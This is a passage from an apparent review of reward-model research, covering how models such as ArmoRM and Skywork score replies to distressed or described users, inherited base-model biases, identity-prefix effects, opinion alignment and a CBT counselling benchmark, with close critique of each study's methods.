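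One likely explanation is ArmoRM's design. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It first gives a response 19 separate scores, for objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network, the gate, reads only the prompt and decides how much each objective counts. The final score is

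R = g₁(x) · r₁ + g₂(x) · r₂ + … + g₁₉(x) · r₁₉,

where the r's are the response's scores on the objectives (after a correction for the tendency to favour long responses) and the g's are weights that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count for a lot when a prompt could easily lead to a harmful response, and for little when the user needs help with a maths problem. ArmoRM is therefore built to violate state-invariance whenever a description of the user changes the weights.

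Suppose the only objectives are safety and helpfulness. Reply A scores 0.9 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, and reply B scores 0.7 for both. When safety has 20% of the weight, A gets 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66 and B gets 0.70. If a card with the words "high anxiety" is added to the prompt and the gate raises the weight of safety to 60%, A's score rises to 0.78 while B's stays at 0.70, so A now ranks above B. An experimenter who scored only one of the replies would miss this change in ranking, and would conclude either that the model scores replies to anxious users higher (from A) or that the user's state has no effect (from B).

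These numbers are invented, and nobody has reported how the gate responds to Harry and colleagues' cards. The cards may also change the 19 scores, since the network reads the prompt and response together. But there is other evidence that ArmoRM's final score depends heavily on the prompt. On one set of rated responses, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 81% of the variation in the final score was between prompts, compared with 51% for the helpfulness score and about zero for human ratings. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying how reward models work internally, treats the gate as a reason not to describe ArmoRM by a single scoring direction.

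Formatting might also have affected the scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used nearly every model's own chat format. When they removed just the end-of-text marker, the average gap between a response's score under its own prompt and its score under an unrelated one shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of five models. Harry and colleagues print one plain format for all three reward models and don't say whether they adapted it to each model. If they didn't, the effects could be larger or smaller in normal use.

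### Why higher scores for distressed users need not help them

The study also lacked a second reply to each question as a control. With two replies, the researchers could have measured the difference between the replies' scores under each card, and training depends on that difference.

Harry and colleagues nevertheless interpret the scores as predictions about users: one model predicts that vulnerable users will prefer the response and the other that they will dislike it, and "They cannot both be right". But each question had only one response, so there was no alternative to prefer it to. The experiment compares a response with itself under two descriptions of the reader. Training on pairs, which produced the Skywork models in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study, gives no basis for such a comparison. The disagreement is a little more meaningful for ArmoRM, whose 19 scores predict ratings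 on fixed scales, although Wang and colleagues used pairs to train the gate that combines them.

The paper claims that an assistant optimised with ArmoRM "learns to prioritize vulnerable users", but it is unclear what this would involve. Developers supply the training prompts, so the assistant could prioritise distressed users only by giving them better replies. To learn this, it would need ArmoRM to score better replies to those users above worse ones. ArmoRM might do so, or it might give all replies to them high scores with almost no difference between good and bad, in which case the assistant would learn very little about how to treat them. Skywork could give all of these replies low scores and still separate good from bad sharply, which would make it more useful for training. The d values are compatible with all of these possibilities.

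The level of the scores does matter when developers filter training data across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of a pool of responses, then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score, which they had estimated from separately generated responses. This replaced 28% of the selected responses for ArmoRM's helpfulness score and 50% for one of the older Skywork models. A filter based on that Skywork model might therefore lose many conversations with distressed users, and one based on ArmoRM might keep too many, but this is an inference, as is any effect on the finished assistant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no clear difference between small models trained on data from the two kinds of filter. However, neither model won more than 51% of comparisons with the starting model, so the test could hardly have detected a difference.

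### Whether a fair scorer should ignore the user

GPT-4o wrote the answers in the reward experiment without knowing who the user was, so it couldn't tailor them to the user. Harry and colleagues call a professor who replies this way state-blind, but under state-invariance a reward model would have to avoid scoring such a reply lower for the anxious student.

A good reward model might well give a generic answer a lower score when the prompt describes the user. If the distressed user needs gentle guidance, as that archetype's description says, a brisk list of steps should score lower for them than for the Driven-Assertive user. Skywork and DeBERTa gave lower scores with every description, as we would expect if they penalised answers for ignoring information about the user. The effects also seem larger on the dilemmas, where the researchers wanted the user's psychology to matter. But scores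 would also fall if these models handled long, unfamiliar prompts badly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. ArmoRM gave higher scores with all six descriptions, and it is hard to see why an answer written for nobody in particular should suit all six people better than it suits an unknown user.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the same answer should be scored differently depending on the user. The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money, in questions that revealed nothing about the user. People who had worked in healthcare or financial advising wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, covering debt, isolation, chronic illness and limited access to help. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale,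 with and without the profile. Without it, the answers averaged around 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers averaged around 3, or "somewhat unsafe", while for clients with low vulnerability they stayed at 5 or rose towards 6.

The judge in that study violates state-invariance, and it seems right to do so. Advice to invest spare cash may be sensible for someone with savings but ruinous for someone behind on the rent. Still, Kempermann and colleagues didn't validate the judge's ratings against human ones, and a language model might lower its rating whenever a profile sounds bleak, which is the kind of reaction Harry and colleagues worry about. Kempermann and colleagues also studied vulnerability in people's circumstances, so applying their findings to emotional distress is an inference. It is probably a weaker one, because a reply that ignores someone's panic usually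 does less damage than one that ignores their debts.

The analogy with teaching is a good one for developers who filter data across prompts or compare the average scores of assistants with different users. These developers are like inspectors who mark professors. Suppose two inspectors watch a professor reassure an anxious student well, and one raises the mark because the student is anxious while the other lowers it for the same reason. At least one of them is marking the student, and adaptation does not excuse that. Or suppose the inspectors rank professors who teach different classes. A fixed deduction for every struggling student would then punish the professors who agree to teach them.

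But it holds the quality of the teaching constant, whereas the experiment holds the words constant. A requirement closer to the analogy would be that equally suitable replies get equal scores:

RM(r_i | q, a_i) = RM(r_j | q, a_j) whenever r_i suits user a_i as well as r_j suits user a_j.

This would let a reward model rank replies differently for the two students while still ruling out a penalty for being anxious. But someone would have to decide which replies are equally suitable. State-invariance in its original form needs only a copy of the reply and a second profile, which is presumably a large part of its appeal.

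The original form is the right one for measuring what a reply says, not how good it is for the reader. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) uses this kind of measure on 324 conversations in which users, only some of whom express distress, bring premature decisions to six commercial models. A language model then scores how strongly each reply encourages the user to go ahead. It is given only the reply, so the user's state can affect the score only through the reply's text. This is sensible, because the amount of encouragement in a text is the same whoever reads it. But a scorer without information about the reader can't judge whether that much encouragement is good for a distressed person. The study also includes replies written to people who had expressed distress, which the reward experiment lacks.

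### The test of "state-blind" assistants

In a companion test, Harry and colleagues examined whether assistants adapt to the user. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered the same 127 questions with no profile and with each of the six cards. A separate model converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, which the researchers used to calculate how similar the answers were across the seven conditions. A similarity of 1 would mean no difference. The average similarity was .768 for Llama, .819 for GPT-4o and .846 for Qwen. They conclude that the assistants respond to the presence of a profile but don't distinguish between profiles, so that distressed and driven users receive "essentially identical responses".

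The instructions, however, told the assistant that it *was* the person on the card and should "Respond authentically as this person", so no user received these answers. When Llama played the distressed person and commented on the idea that military strength ensures peace, it wrote "Am I overthinking this?" That is a passable imitation of an anxious person but would be a strange thing to say to one. The test measures how much the assistants vary their role-play. An assistant could be poor at imitating anxious people and very good at comforting them, or the other way round.

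Even as a test of role-play, it doesn't show that the answers were nearly identical. The evidence that the assistants failed to distinguish between profiles is an analysis of variance with F = 2.18 and p = .054. The paper's averages reproduce this F value if the analysis compared how far each profile's answers were from the answers without a profile. Those distances ranged from 0.194 to 0.219. But two answers can be equally far from a third and also far from each other, so direct comparisons between profiles are more informative. The three most similar pairs of profiles had similarities of .823 to .833, and the distressed and driven users were not among them.

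A similarity of .8 is also hard to interpret. Two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they will look fairly similar whoever is supposed to be speaking. The researchers compared the scores with 1 and found that the answers differed significantly from identical ones. They could instead have had each assistant answer twice with the same card and used the similarity of those two answers as the baseline.

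Harry and colleagues connect their two experiments by suggesting that assistants may be state-blind because RLHF can't teach them to adapt when the reward signal is inconsistent. But the inconsistency they found is between reward models, and Skywork's scores don't affect an assistant trained on ArmoRM alone. ArmoRM's own scores could be consistent. ArmoRM would prevent the assistant from learning to adapt only if it ranked replies to distressed users erratically, or in the same way as replies to everyone else. Either is possible, but testing this would require scores for at least two replies to the same question.

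## How reward models respond to tone, social identity and opinion

In the profile experiment, every card raised ArmoRM's scores and lowered Skywork's. Other researchers have compared reward models on text that varies in tone, academic subject, gender, race or political opinion. Their results help show whether reward models usually make the same errors or different ones, and why. None of these studies tested distressed users, so any conclusions about distress are inferences. But most of them scored several responses to the same prompt, which the profile experiment did not, so they could measure differences that affect training.

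### Every token as an answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, and each model's vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 of them, including emoji and fragments of code. Nine of the models were from the top twenty of RewardBench, the predecessor of Malik and colleagues' benchmark. Six of the ten, including ArmoRM and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, were based on Meta's Llama language models, and the other four on Google's Gemma models.

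One small Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. These words don't answer the question, but they shouldn't rank near "Hitler".

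Christian and colleagues measured how steeply reward models' scores rose or fell with experts' ratings of words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), treating positive and negative words separately. In eight of the ten models, the slope was steeper for positive words, so those models separated "good" from "wonderful" more sharply than "bad" from "terrible". Nine models showed this pattern when the question asked for the best thing. When it asked for the worst thing, negative words correctly scored higher, and the slope was on average steeper for negative words, though only five of the ten models showed this reversal. Reward models therefore differ in how a negative question changes their sensitivity. They might also differ in how sharply they separate replies to a gloomy message, but a quiz question about the worst thing ever is very different from a message from someone in distress.

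The study also compared the models' rankings with a human ranking of about 7,500 items. The human ranking came from 12,515 users of the website EloEverything, who chose between pairs of things such as bike lanes and sliced bread. The study measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.29 between a model and the users, and 0.55 between two models, which means that two models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties.

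If the models agreed with each other only through what they shared with these users, we would expect a τ of only about 0.12 between two of them, assuming roughly normal scores. They agree more than that, so they must depart from the users in similar ways. For instance, "Black people" ranked about 200th among the users and about 6,600th for the average model. The users aren't a representative sample, so not every departure is an error, but this one is hard to defend. The models' top-ranked items could still be idiosyncratic. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

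### What a reward model keeps from its base model

A reward model starts as a language model, and this base model may explain the difference between "love" and "freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing. They used a psychological word list that distinguishes *agency*, pursuing one's own goals ("success", "skills"), from *communion*, forming relationships ("love", "friends").

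Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. This pattern reversed for the negative questions. The differences were medium-sized (d between 0.40 and 0.43). Llama-based models also scored communion words highly. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models.

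Gemma-based models also ranked words about care higher. Reassurance uses more of these words than a list of steps does, so a Gemma-based reward model might favour the reassurance reply by a larger margin. This is a guess based on one-word answers. The next section covers differences between base models on counselling replies.

The same pattern was present before any reward training. Christian and colleagues looked at how probable Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B considered each word as an answer, and found the same split in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions. They then used the formula for the optimal policy in reverse, to find the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama:

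r(x, y) = β log(π_Llama(y|x) / π_Gemma(y|x)) + c(x).

In practice, this formula gives extreme rewards to tokens that neither model would produce. If Llama gives a token a probability of one in a billion and Gemma one in a trillion, the ratio is 1,000. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference in log probability by the average of the two probabilities. By this measure, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

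The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They started from the same two language models and used identical data and settings, so only the base model differed. When they trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork's dataset, the gap between the two reward models narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training. With a different dataset, they varied the amount from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The gap shrank as the data grew, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. But reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. A wide gap also remained between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although that group used a method designed to preserve more of the base model.

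According to the 2026 study, the developer trained both models on the same preference data, so a difference in the data can't explain why words for violence were at the bottom of the Gemma-based model's list and code fragments at the bottom of the Llama-based model's. This casts doubt on the 2025 study's suggestion that the words for violence were a trace of training for harmlessness and the code fragments a trace of training for helpfulness.

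### Abstracts from eight disciplines

Reward models agree much more in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether they treat social groups equally. The groups are eight academic disciplines, including physics, economics and computer science. For each discipline, the researchers collected 2,000 papers, turned each title into a request to write the abstract, and used the real abstract as the response. Because experts had written all the abstracts, the researchers assumed they were equally good and expected a fair reward model to give every discipline the same average score.

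None of the eight reward models scored abstracts from all eight disciplines alike. The F-statistic compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups, and should be about 1 if the groups don't differ. But with 16,000 abstracts, even a small difference produces a large F, so the table also gives η², the share of variation in scores associated with discipline. The last column shows how closely each model's eight group averages follow those of Nemotron, the largest model in the study.

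| Reward model | F | η² | Correlation with Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 70 | 3% | −.26 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 135 | 6% | .82 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 156 | 6% | −.74 |
| FsfairX-Llama3 | 233 | 9% | .95 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 270 | 11% | .99 |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B | 385 | 14% | .94 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 428 | 16% | – |
| Mistral-RM-RAFT | 518 | 18% | .99 |

ArmoRM has the smallest differences. It also does best on a second measure, the gap between the highest and lowest group averages divided by the overall average, with 9.78% compared with 12.49% for Nemotron and between 40% and 263% for the rest. But this measure depends on where zero falls on a model's scale. Adding 100 to every score would make any reward model look almost perfectly fair without changing anything in training. One model gets a gap of −112% because its average score is negative. Song and colleagues conclude from this measure that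 the best reward models are also the fairest. The F-statistics don't support this, since Nemotron, which ranked first on RewardBench at the time, has the second-highest.

"Unfairness" is also a strong word for these results. Economics and physics abstracts differ in length, notation and style, and the prompts contain no information about the user beyond an indirect indication of their interests. Since each response answers a different prompt, the gaps may only be shifts that apply equally to all responses to a prompt, which do not affect RLHF.

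Five of the seven other models correlate with Nemotron above .8, so most of them favour the same disciplines. These five are not fully independent, because overlapping groups of researchers developed three of them. The exceptions are ArmoRM (−.26) and Eurus (−.74). With only eight averages to compare, ArmoRM's negative correlation could easily be due to chance, and Eurus's is a little less likely to be.

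Most models agree in Song and colleagues' study, whereas Harry and colleagues found opposite signs for user profiles. One reason is that the studies use different baselines. Song and colleagues compare disciplines with each other, while Harry and colleagues compare prompts that contain a profile card with prompts that don't. We can also compare the six cards with each other by correlating the models' d values across them. ArmoRM correlates at −.69 with Skywork and .42 with DeBERTa, and Skywork and DeBERTa correlate at .35. With six cards, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero, so the profile experiment doesn't show whether the models rank the six users alike.

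The studies also vary different things. In the benchmark, the response itself changes from one discipline to the next, and reward models may well share a bias toward features such as length or plain language. In the profile experiment, the response stays the same and an odd block of text appears before the question. Training would have done little to make the models' scores change in the same way when that text is added. Finally, the two studies have only ArmoRM in common, and it departs from the majority in both.

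### Identity statements before a reply

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He et al., 2025) tested the effect of putting a short statement, such as "I am a woman." or "I am black.", in front of an otherwise unchanged response. The researchers trained their own reward models, mostly on Reddit advice threads, where upvotes show which of two comments readers preferred. Unlike most reward models, these took both responses as input at once, and the researchers compared the scores for the two possible orders.

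The first test compared two versions of the same response that differed only in their prefix. A reward model that ignored the prefix would choose each version half the time. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on r/legaladvice preferred "I am a woman." to no prefix in 98.8% of cases and to "I am a man." in 90.5%. It preferred "I am black." to "I am white." in 79.4%.

In the second test, the researchers added prefixes to pairs of different responses and checked whether the model still chose the one that readers had preferred. It did so 79% of the time without prefixes. Accuracy fell to 61% when "I am a woman." came before the worse response and rose to 88% when it came before the better one, so the prefix often outweighed the legal advice. Both responses answer the same question, so this preference would affect training, and the assistant could learn to claim an identity it doesn't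 have.

The statement describes the person giving advice, not the person asking for it, so a closer parallel for our subject would be a reply that opens with "I have struggled with anxiety too". If Reddit readers like such disclosures, a reward model trained on their votes might give high scores to replies that include them when the user is distressed, even if the assistant has no such past. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this.

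The researchers tested seven base models on the same legal-advice data, and all seven reacted strongly to the prefixes. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 0.5 means always choosing the same prefix, the average for gender was between 0.36 and 0.48. Before training, when the researchers asked the base models which response was better, each model had its own pattern of preferences. For instance, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon-7B the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the models' preferences were largely the same, favoring "woman" over the other gender prefixes and "black" over the other racial ones.

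Training on a different dataset gave different preferences. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data contain responses written by language models, and reward models trained on them scored responses highest with no prefix, followed by "woman" and then "man". Among the racial prefixes, "white" now tended to score higher than "black". The versions without a prefix may have scored highest because a human self-description looks out of place in front of machine-written text.

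Kumar and colleagues also reduced the problem by adding three copies of every training pair, with randomly chosen prefixes and the original preference. Models trained on this larger set lost much less accuracy when a prefix appeared, even if it was of a kind they hadn't seen in training. The same method could be tried with statements of distress, but it assumes that the statement shouldn't change which response is better. That is reasonable for an adviser's gender, but a good reply should take a user's panic into account, and this training could teach the reward model to ignore it.

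The finding that models converge seems to contradict the work on inherited values, where removing most of a difference between base models took about 100,000 preference pairs. Kumar and colleagues' Reddit datasets had only around 10,000 each. A possible explanation is that a base model's leanings survive wherever the preference data don't contradict them. Advice threads may contain strong evidence about how readers react to an adviser who mentions being a woman, but almost none about whether freedom is better than love. If so, the choice of base model would matter more for distressed users when few of the training conversations involve distress. However, the studies also differ in their training methods and in what they measured, which could account for the conflicting results.

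### Whose opinions the scores match

Political and social questions have no correct answer, so a reward model can only agree with some people more than others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score every option in a set of multiple-choice questions. To compare a model with a population, she turned its scores into percentages by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total for all the options. Her measure of alignment is 1 when these percentages match the distribution of people's answers and 0 when they are as different as possible.

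Reward models' agreement with all respondents on PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. This figure depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. But the models were fairly consistent about which groups they matched best. On 493 questions from American opinion surveys, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.67 across 60 groups. It was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

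Neither result shows clearly what a reward model favours. The percentages depend on how widely a model spreads its scores. Scores of 1 and 0 become 73% and 27%, while scores of 10 and 0 become almost exactly 100% and 0%, though the preferred answer is the same. Part of the range from 0.732 to 0.930 may therefore reflect differences in scale. The models could also agree in how they rank groups even if their preferences were weak and quite different, because a model that scored all options equally would best match the groups whose members disagree most among themselves. Comparing the real models with one that scores all options equally would show how much of the .67 comes from this effect.

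Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a description of a person to the prompt, which makes this part of her study the closest to the profile experiment. She used three kinds of description, covering traits such as age, sex and religion. For most models, describing the person as a member of a group did not improve the match with that group's opinions, and for many it made the match worse. The effect sizes were small, between 0.06 and 0.15.

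One of the models that hardly changed was OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, probably the same model whose scores fell by about one standard deviation when Harry and colleagues added a card. Both results can be correct, because Elle's percentages compare answers to the same prompt, so a drop that affects all answers equally cancels out. The profile experiment would record that drop in full. DeBERTa's large reaction to the cards may therefore have been mostly a uniform drop in scores, but the evidence is only suggestive because Elle's descriptions were much shorter than the cards.

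Elle's descriptions did change some rankings in a separate test, where the models chose between sentences that confirmed a stereotype, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. With a description in the prompt, two models became more likely to prefer the stereotype, while DeBERTa became less likely to. On another test of stereotypes, all seven models did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about certain other groups. Elle collected most of her data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

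### How much disagreement is chance

Two reward models can differ even if they share a base model and training data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data, shuffling the order of the examples each time. For each pair of responses, they calculated the mean and standard deviation, across the ten models, of the score margin between the response labellers chose and the one they rejected.

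Three of their examples show when chance matters:

| Request | Average margin | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The home address of a singer | 9.16 | 0.99 |
| Help with a running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 |

None of ten numbers can be more than three standard deviations from their average. All ten models must therefore have agreed with the labellers in preferring the refusal to give out the address, and disagreed with them about studying. The models were divided only on the running routine, where the two responses were nearly identical questions about what the user wanted.

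Shuffling the data thus changed the winner only when the responses were close to a tie. Even a small margin between such responses can strongly affect the resulting policy. A margin of 0.22 corresponds to only a 55% chance that a labeller prefers the first response, but with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the optimal policy would produce the favoured response nine times as often as the other. If a reward model scores reassurance and practical steps almost equally, the order of its training data could therefore determine which one a distressed user usually gets.

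The average margin was also negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models' average scores favored the response labeled as worse. Wang and colleagues suspected errors in the labels and asked GPT-4 to judge a separate set of pairs. Among the 500 pairs where the reward models' scores conflicted most strongly with the labels, GPT-4 agreed with the labels only 16% of the time. When several reward models depart from human choices in the same way, the error may therefore be in the labels.

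This experiment is older than most of the others, and its margins aren't comparable with word rankings or win rates, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the disagreement in those studies was due to chance. However, chance alone is unlikely to explain why "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in every pairing of two model families, or why six different base models preferred the same prefix.

### Causes with evidence and causes without

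Experiments have tested the effects of the base model and of chance separately, changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. The evidence that training data matter is almost as good. Different base models converged after training on the same Reddit threads, and training on Anthropic's data gave a different order of preference. But the two datasets differ in many ways, including who wrote the responses and how people expressed their preferences, so we don't know which feature of the data was responsible.

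In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small Llama-based model on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, so that each pair of responses was included in 20 subsets and left out of five. They compared how well the reward models predicted people's choice when the pair was in the training data and when it wasn't, then looked for features of the pairs associated with the difference.

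One of the strongest predictors in PRISM was which of the 21 language models had written the response. The reward models had apparently learned to recognise the style of popular chatbots. In a second dataset, the models predicted unseen choices less well for people with little formal education, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Neither feature would mean much outside its dataset. A reward model trained on other data would learn different patterns, which could explain some of the disagreement between models.

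Other tendencies might be common to most reward models. On unseen pairs, Verhoeven and colleagues' models tended to give higher scores to longer responses and to responses that did what the user had asked, even when people had chosen otherwise. Many reward models could therefore score a short reply lower on both counts if it comforts a distressed user before offering any solutions. However, Verhoeven and colleagues describe their findings as associations, and we are extending them to distressed users ourselves.

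The effect of a reward model's design is still conjecture. ArmoRM's gate might explain why it behaves differently from other models, and the method that preserves more of the base model might explain why some differences persist after training on 630,000 pairs. None of these studies tested either explanation.

A difference in base-model family is probably not the main cause of the opposite signs in the profile experiment. ArmoRM is based on Llama 3, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model in Christian and colleagues' list is based on Llama 3.1. If Harry and colleagues used that Skywork model or a close relative, the two reward models whose results differed most sharply were built on nearly the same base model. The preference data, ArmoRM's design and the way each model handles an unfamiliar prompt format are likelier causes, but no existing experiment separates their effects.

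## Whether reward models prefer the replies that counsellors and users prefer

To test how reward models rank replies to distressed people, researchers need at least two replies to the same person and a judgement about which is better. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides both for clients in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which a counsellor helps people question unhelpful thoughts and practise new behaviour. The benchmark uses 118 cases of six sessions each, some from textbooks and the American Psychological Association's website and others from a dataset of synthetic counselling dialogues.

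Each prompt contains a summary of a case's earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the last few turns of conversation. The reference reply is what the counsellor in the case said next. Ten language models wrote the rival replies and were told to include one or more of 21 harms, which a review of psychotherapy research had collected from clients' reports. They include not listening, judging the client, and loss of motivation or hope. Zhou and colleagues wanted the harms to be subtle enough that only an expert would notice them. There are 6,948 pairs, each with one rival reply, and 6,945 Best-of-N sets, each with four.

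In an invented example of the task, a client says she cancelled dinner with friends because they only invite her out of pity. The counsellor asks what makes her think so, and whether her friends have ever done anything that suggests otherwise. The other reply tells her that staying at home was understandable, and that friendships often fade when someone is going through a hard time. This reply treats her fear as a fact and leaves her with less hope than before, though it sounds kind and a hurried reader might prefer it.

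Three licensed CBT practitioners each chose between the two replies in 200 of the real pairs. They picked the reference in 86%, 92% and 94% of pairs, a majority of them picked it in 96%, and all three made the same choice in 84%. Only one combination fits these figures. All three picked the reference in 160 pairs, two of the three picked it in 32, and all three picked the supposedly harmful reply in the remaining eight. About 4% of the labels therefore look wrong, and a reward model shouldn't be expected to score 100%. (The next section covers wider disagreement among clinicians.)

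### How accurate the models were

Zhou and colleagues tested nine reward models and seven LLM judges, which are general language models instructed to choose the best reply. The table shows seven of these sixteen models. We added the last column, which gives the Best-of-N accuracy we would expect if the reference reply had to win four independent comparisons, with a chance of winning each one equal to the model's pairwise accuracy.

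| Model | Type | Pairwise | Best-of-N | Average | Pairwise to the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 86.5% | 67.0% | 76.7% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | LLM judge | 78.0% | 73.4% | 75.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge | 83.7% | 62.7% | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 83.7% | 60.9% | 72.3% | 49.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | Reward model | 76.0% | 48.3% | 62.1% | 33.3% |
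| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 73.1% | 45.6% | 59.3% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | LLM judge | 65.1% | 40.0% | 52.6% | 18.0% |

The reward models' averages range from 52.6% to 76.7%. Even the lowest is above the 35% expected from guessing, which would succeed on 50% of the pairs and 20% of the Best-of-N sets. On the pairs, the best reward model agreed with the labels about as often as the practitioner who agreed with them least.

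Best-of-N scores are lower than pairwise scores partly because the reference has to beat four rivals instead of one. All sixteen models scored higher than they would if the four comparisons were independent, presumably because some references are easy to recognise whatever the rival and others lose to almost anything. The scores therefore don't support Zhou and colleagues' view that models also lose consistency when they face several subtly harmful replies. The drop in the paper's results averages 21 points for LLM judges and 25 for reward models, although the paper describes it as particularly large for the judges. The choice of test also affects the ranking a good deal, since DeepSeek's judge came first on Best-of-N and only ninth on pairs.

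A judge's accuracy also depended on how it was prompted. Llama-3.2-3B's pairwise accuracy fell from 65.1% to 48.0% when it was told to review and revise its choices. Giving it reference material on CBT raised its accuracy to 69.5%.

For the harms, Zhou and colleagues averaged the results of the three best reward models and the three best judges. Pairwise accuracy was highest, at 85.8%, for misbehaviour by the therapist, such as judging or belittling the client, and lowest, at 79.4%, for negative effects of treatment. The hardest harms to detect included increased problems after therapy, loss of motivation or hope, and unpleasant feelings during therapy.

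That is worrying if the models really overlook replies that leave people feeling worse, but the replies themselves may contain hardly any harm. These labels name consequences, which a single reply doesn't contain. An instruction to judge the client tells a language model what to write, whereas an instruction to convey "increased problems after therapy" leaves that unclear. If the practitioners also found these pairs harder, that would suggest the problem lies in the replies and not in the reward models, but the paper gives only the practitioners' totals.

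### The same preference data on two base models

Two of the reward models in the table, one built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B, belong to the same family and are about the same size, yet their pairwise accuracies are 83.7% and 73.1%. We need to know whether they were trained on the same preference data before attributing the gap to the base model.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight reward models, apparently all trained on the same 26 million preference pairs, which were selected from 40 million with the help of human annotators and language models. All eight also use the ordinary Bradley–Terry objective, so the base model is the most likely cause of the gap between the Qwen3-based and Llama-based models. Size can't be the cause, because even the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters did better than the Llama-based one with 8 billion. Still,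 this compares one finished model with another, and the same training settings may have suited Qwen better.

Llama 3.1 8B isn't necessarily a bad starting point for judging counselling replies. Judging by its name, the best reward model on the benchmark is also built on it, and its pairwise accuracy is 13 points higher than that of the Llama-based Skywork model. The two models differ in their preference data and training method. How well a reward model judges counselling replies thus seems to depend on the combination of base model, preference data and training method.

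### What accuracy implies about disagreement

Accuracy measures how often each reward model agrees with the counsellor. It doesn't directly measure how often two reward models agree with each other, but it sets limits. Let the accuracies on the same pairs be a and b, and let x be the share of pairs on which both models are wrong. Each pair has only two replies, so two models that are both wrong have picked the same one. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share

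D = (1 − a) + (1 − b) − 2x

of the pairs. The overlap x can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, and it can be zero if the error rates add up to no more than 1. Hence

|a − b| ≤ D ≤ 2 − a − b.

Given their accuracies, the two Skywork models disagree on at least 10.6% and at most 43.3% of the benchmark's pairs, or between about 740 and 3,010 pairs. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 34.5%. GPT-4o-mini and the Qwen-based Skywork model both score 83.7%, so they could agree almost perfectly or disagree on almost a third of the pairs.

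The upper limit on disagreement is much higher for Best-of-N, because two models that are both wrong can pick different bad replies. The top choices of the two Skywork models could differ in 15.4% to 93.5% of the sets. We therefore can't determine from a leaderboard how consistent reward models are with each other. To measure that, researchers would need the models' choices on each pair, which they could collect using the data and code that Zhou and colleagues have published.

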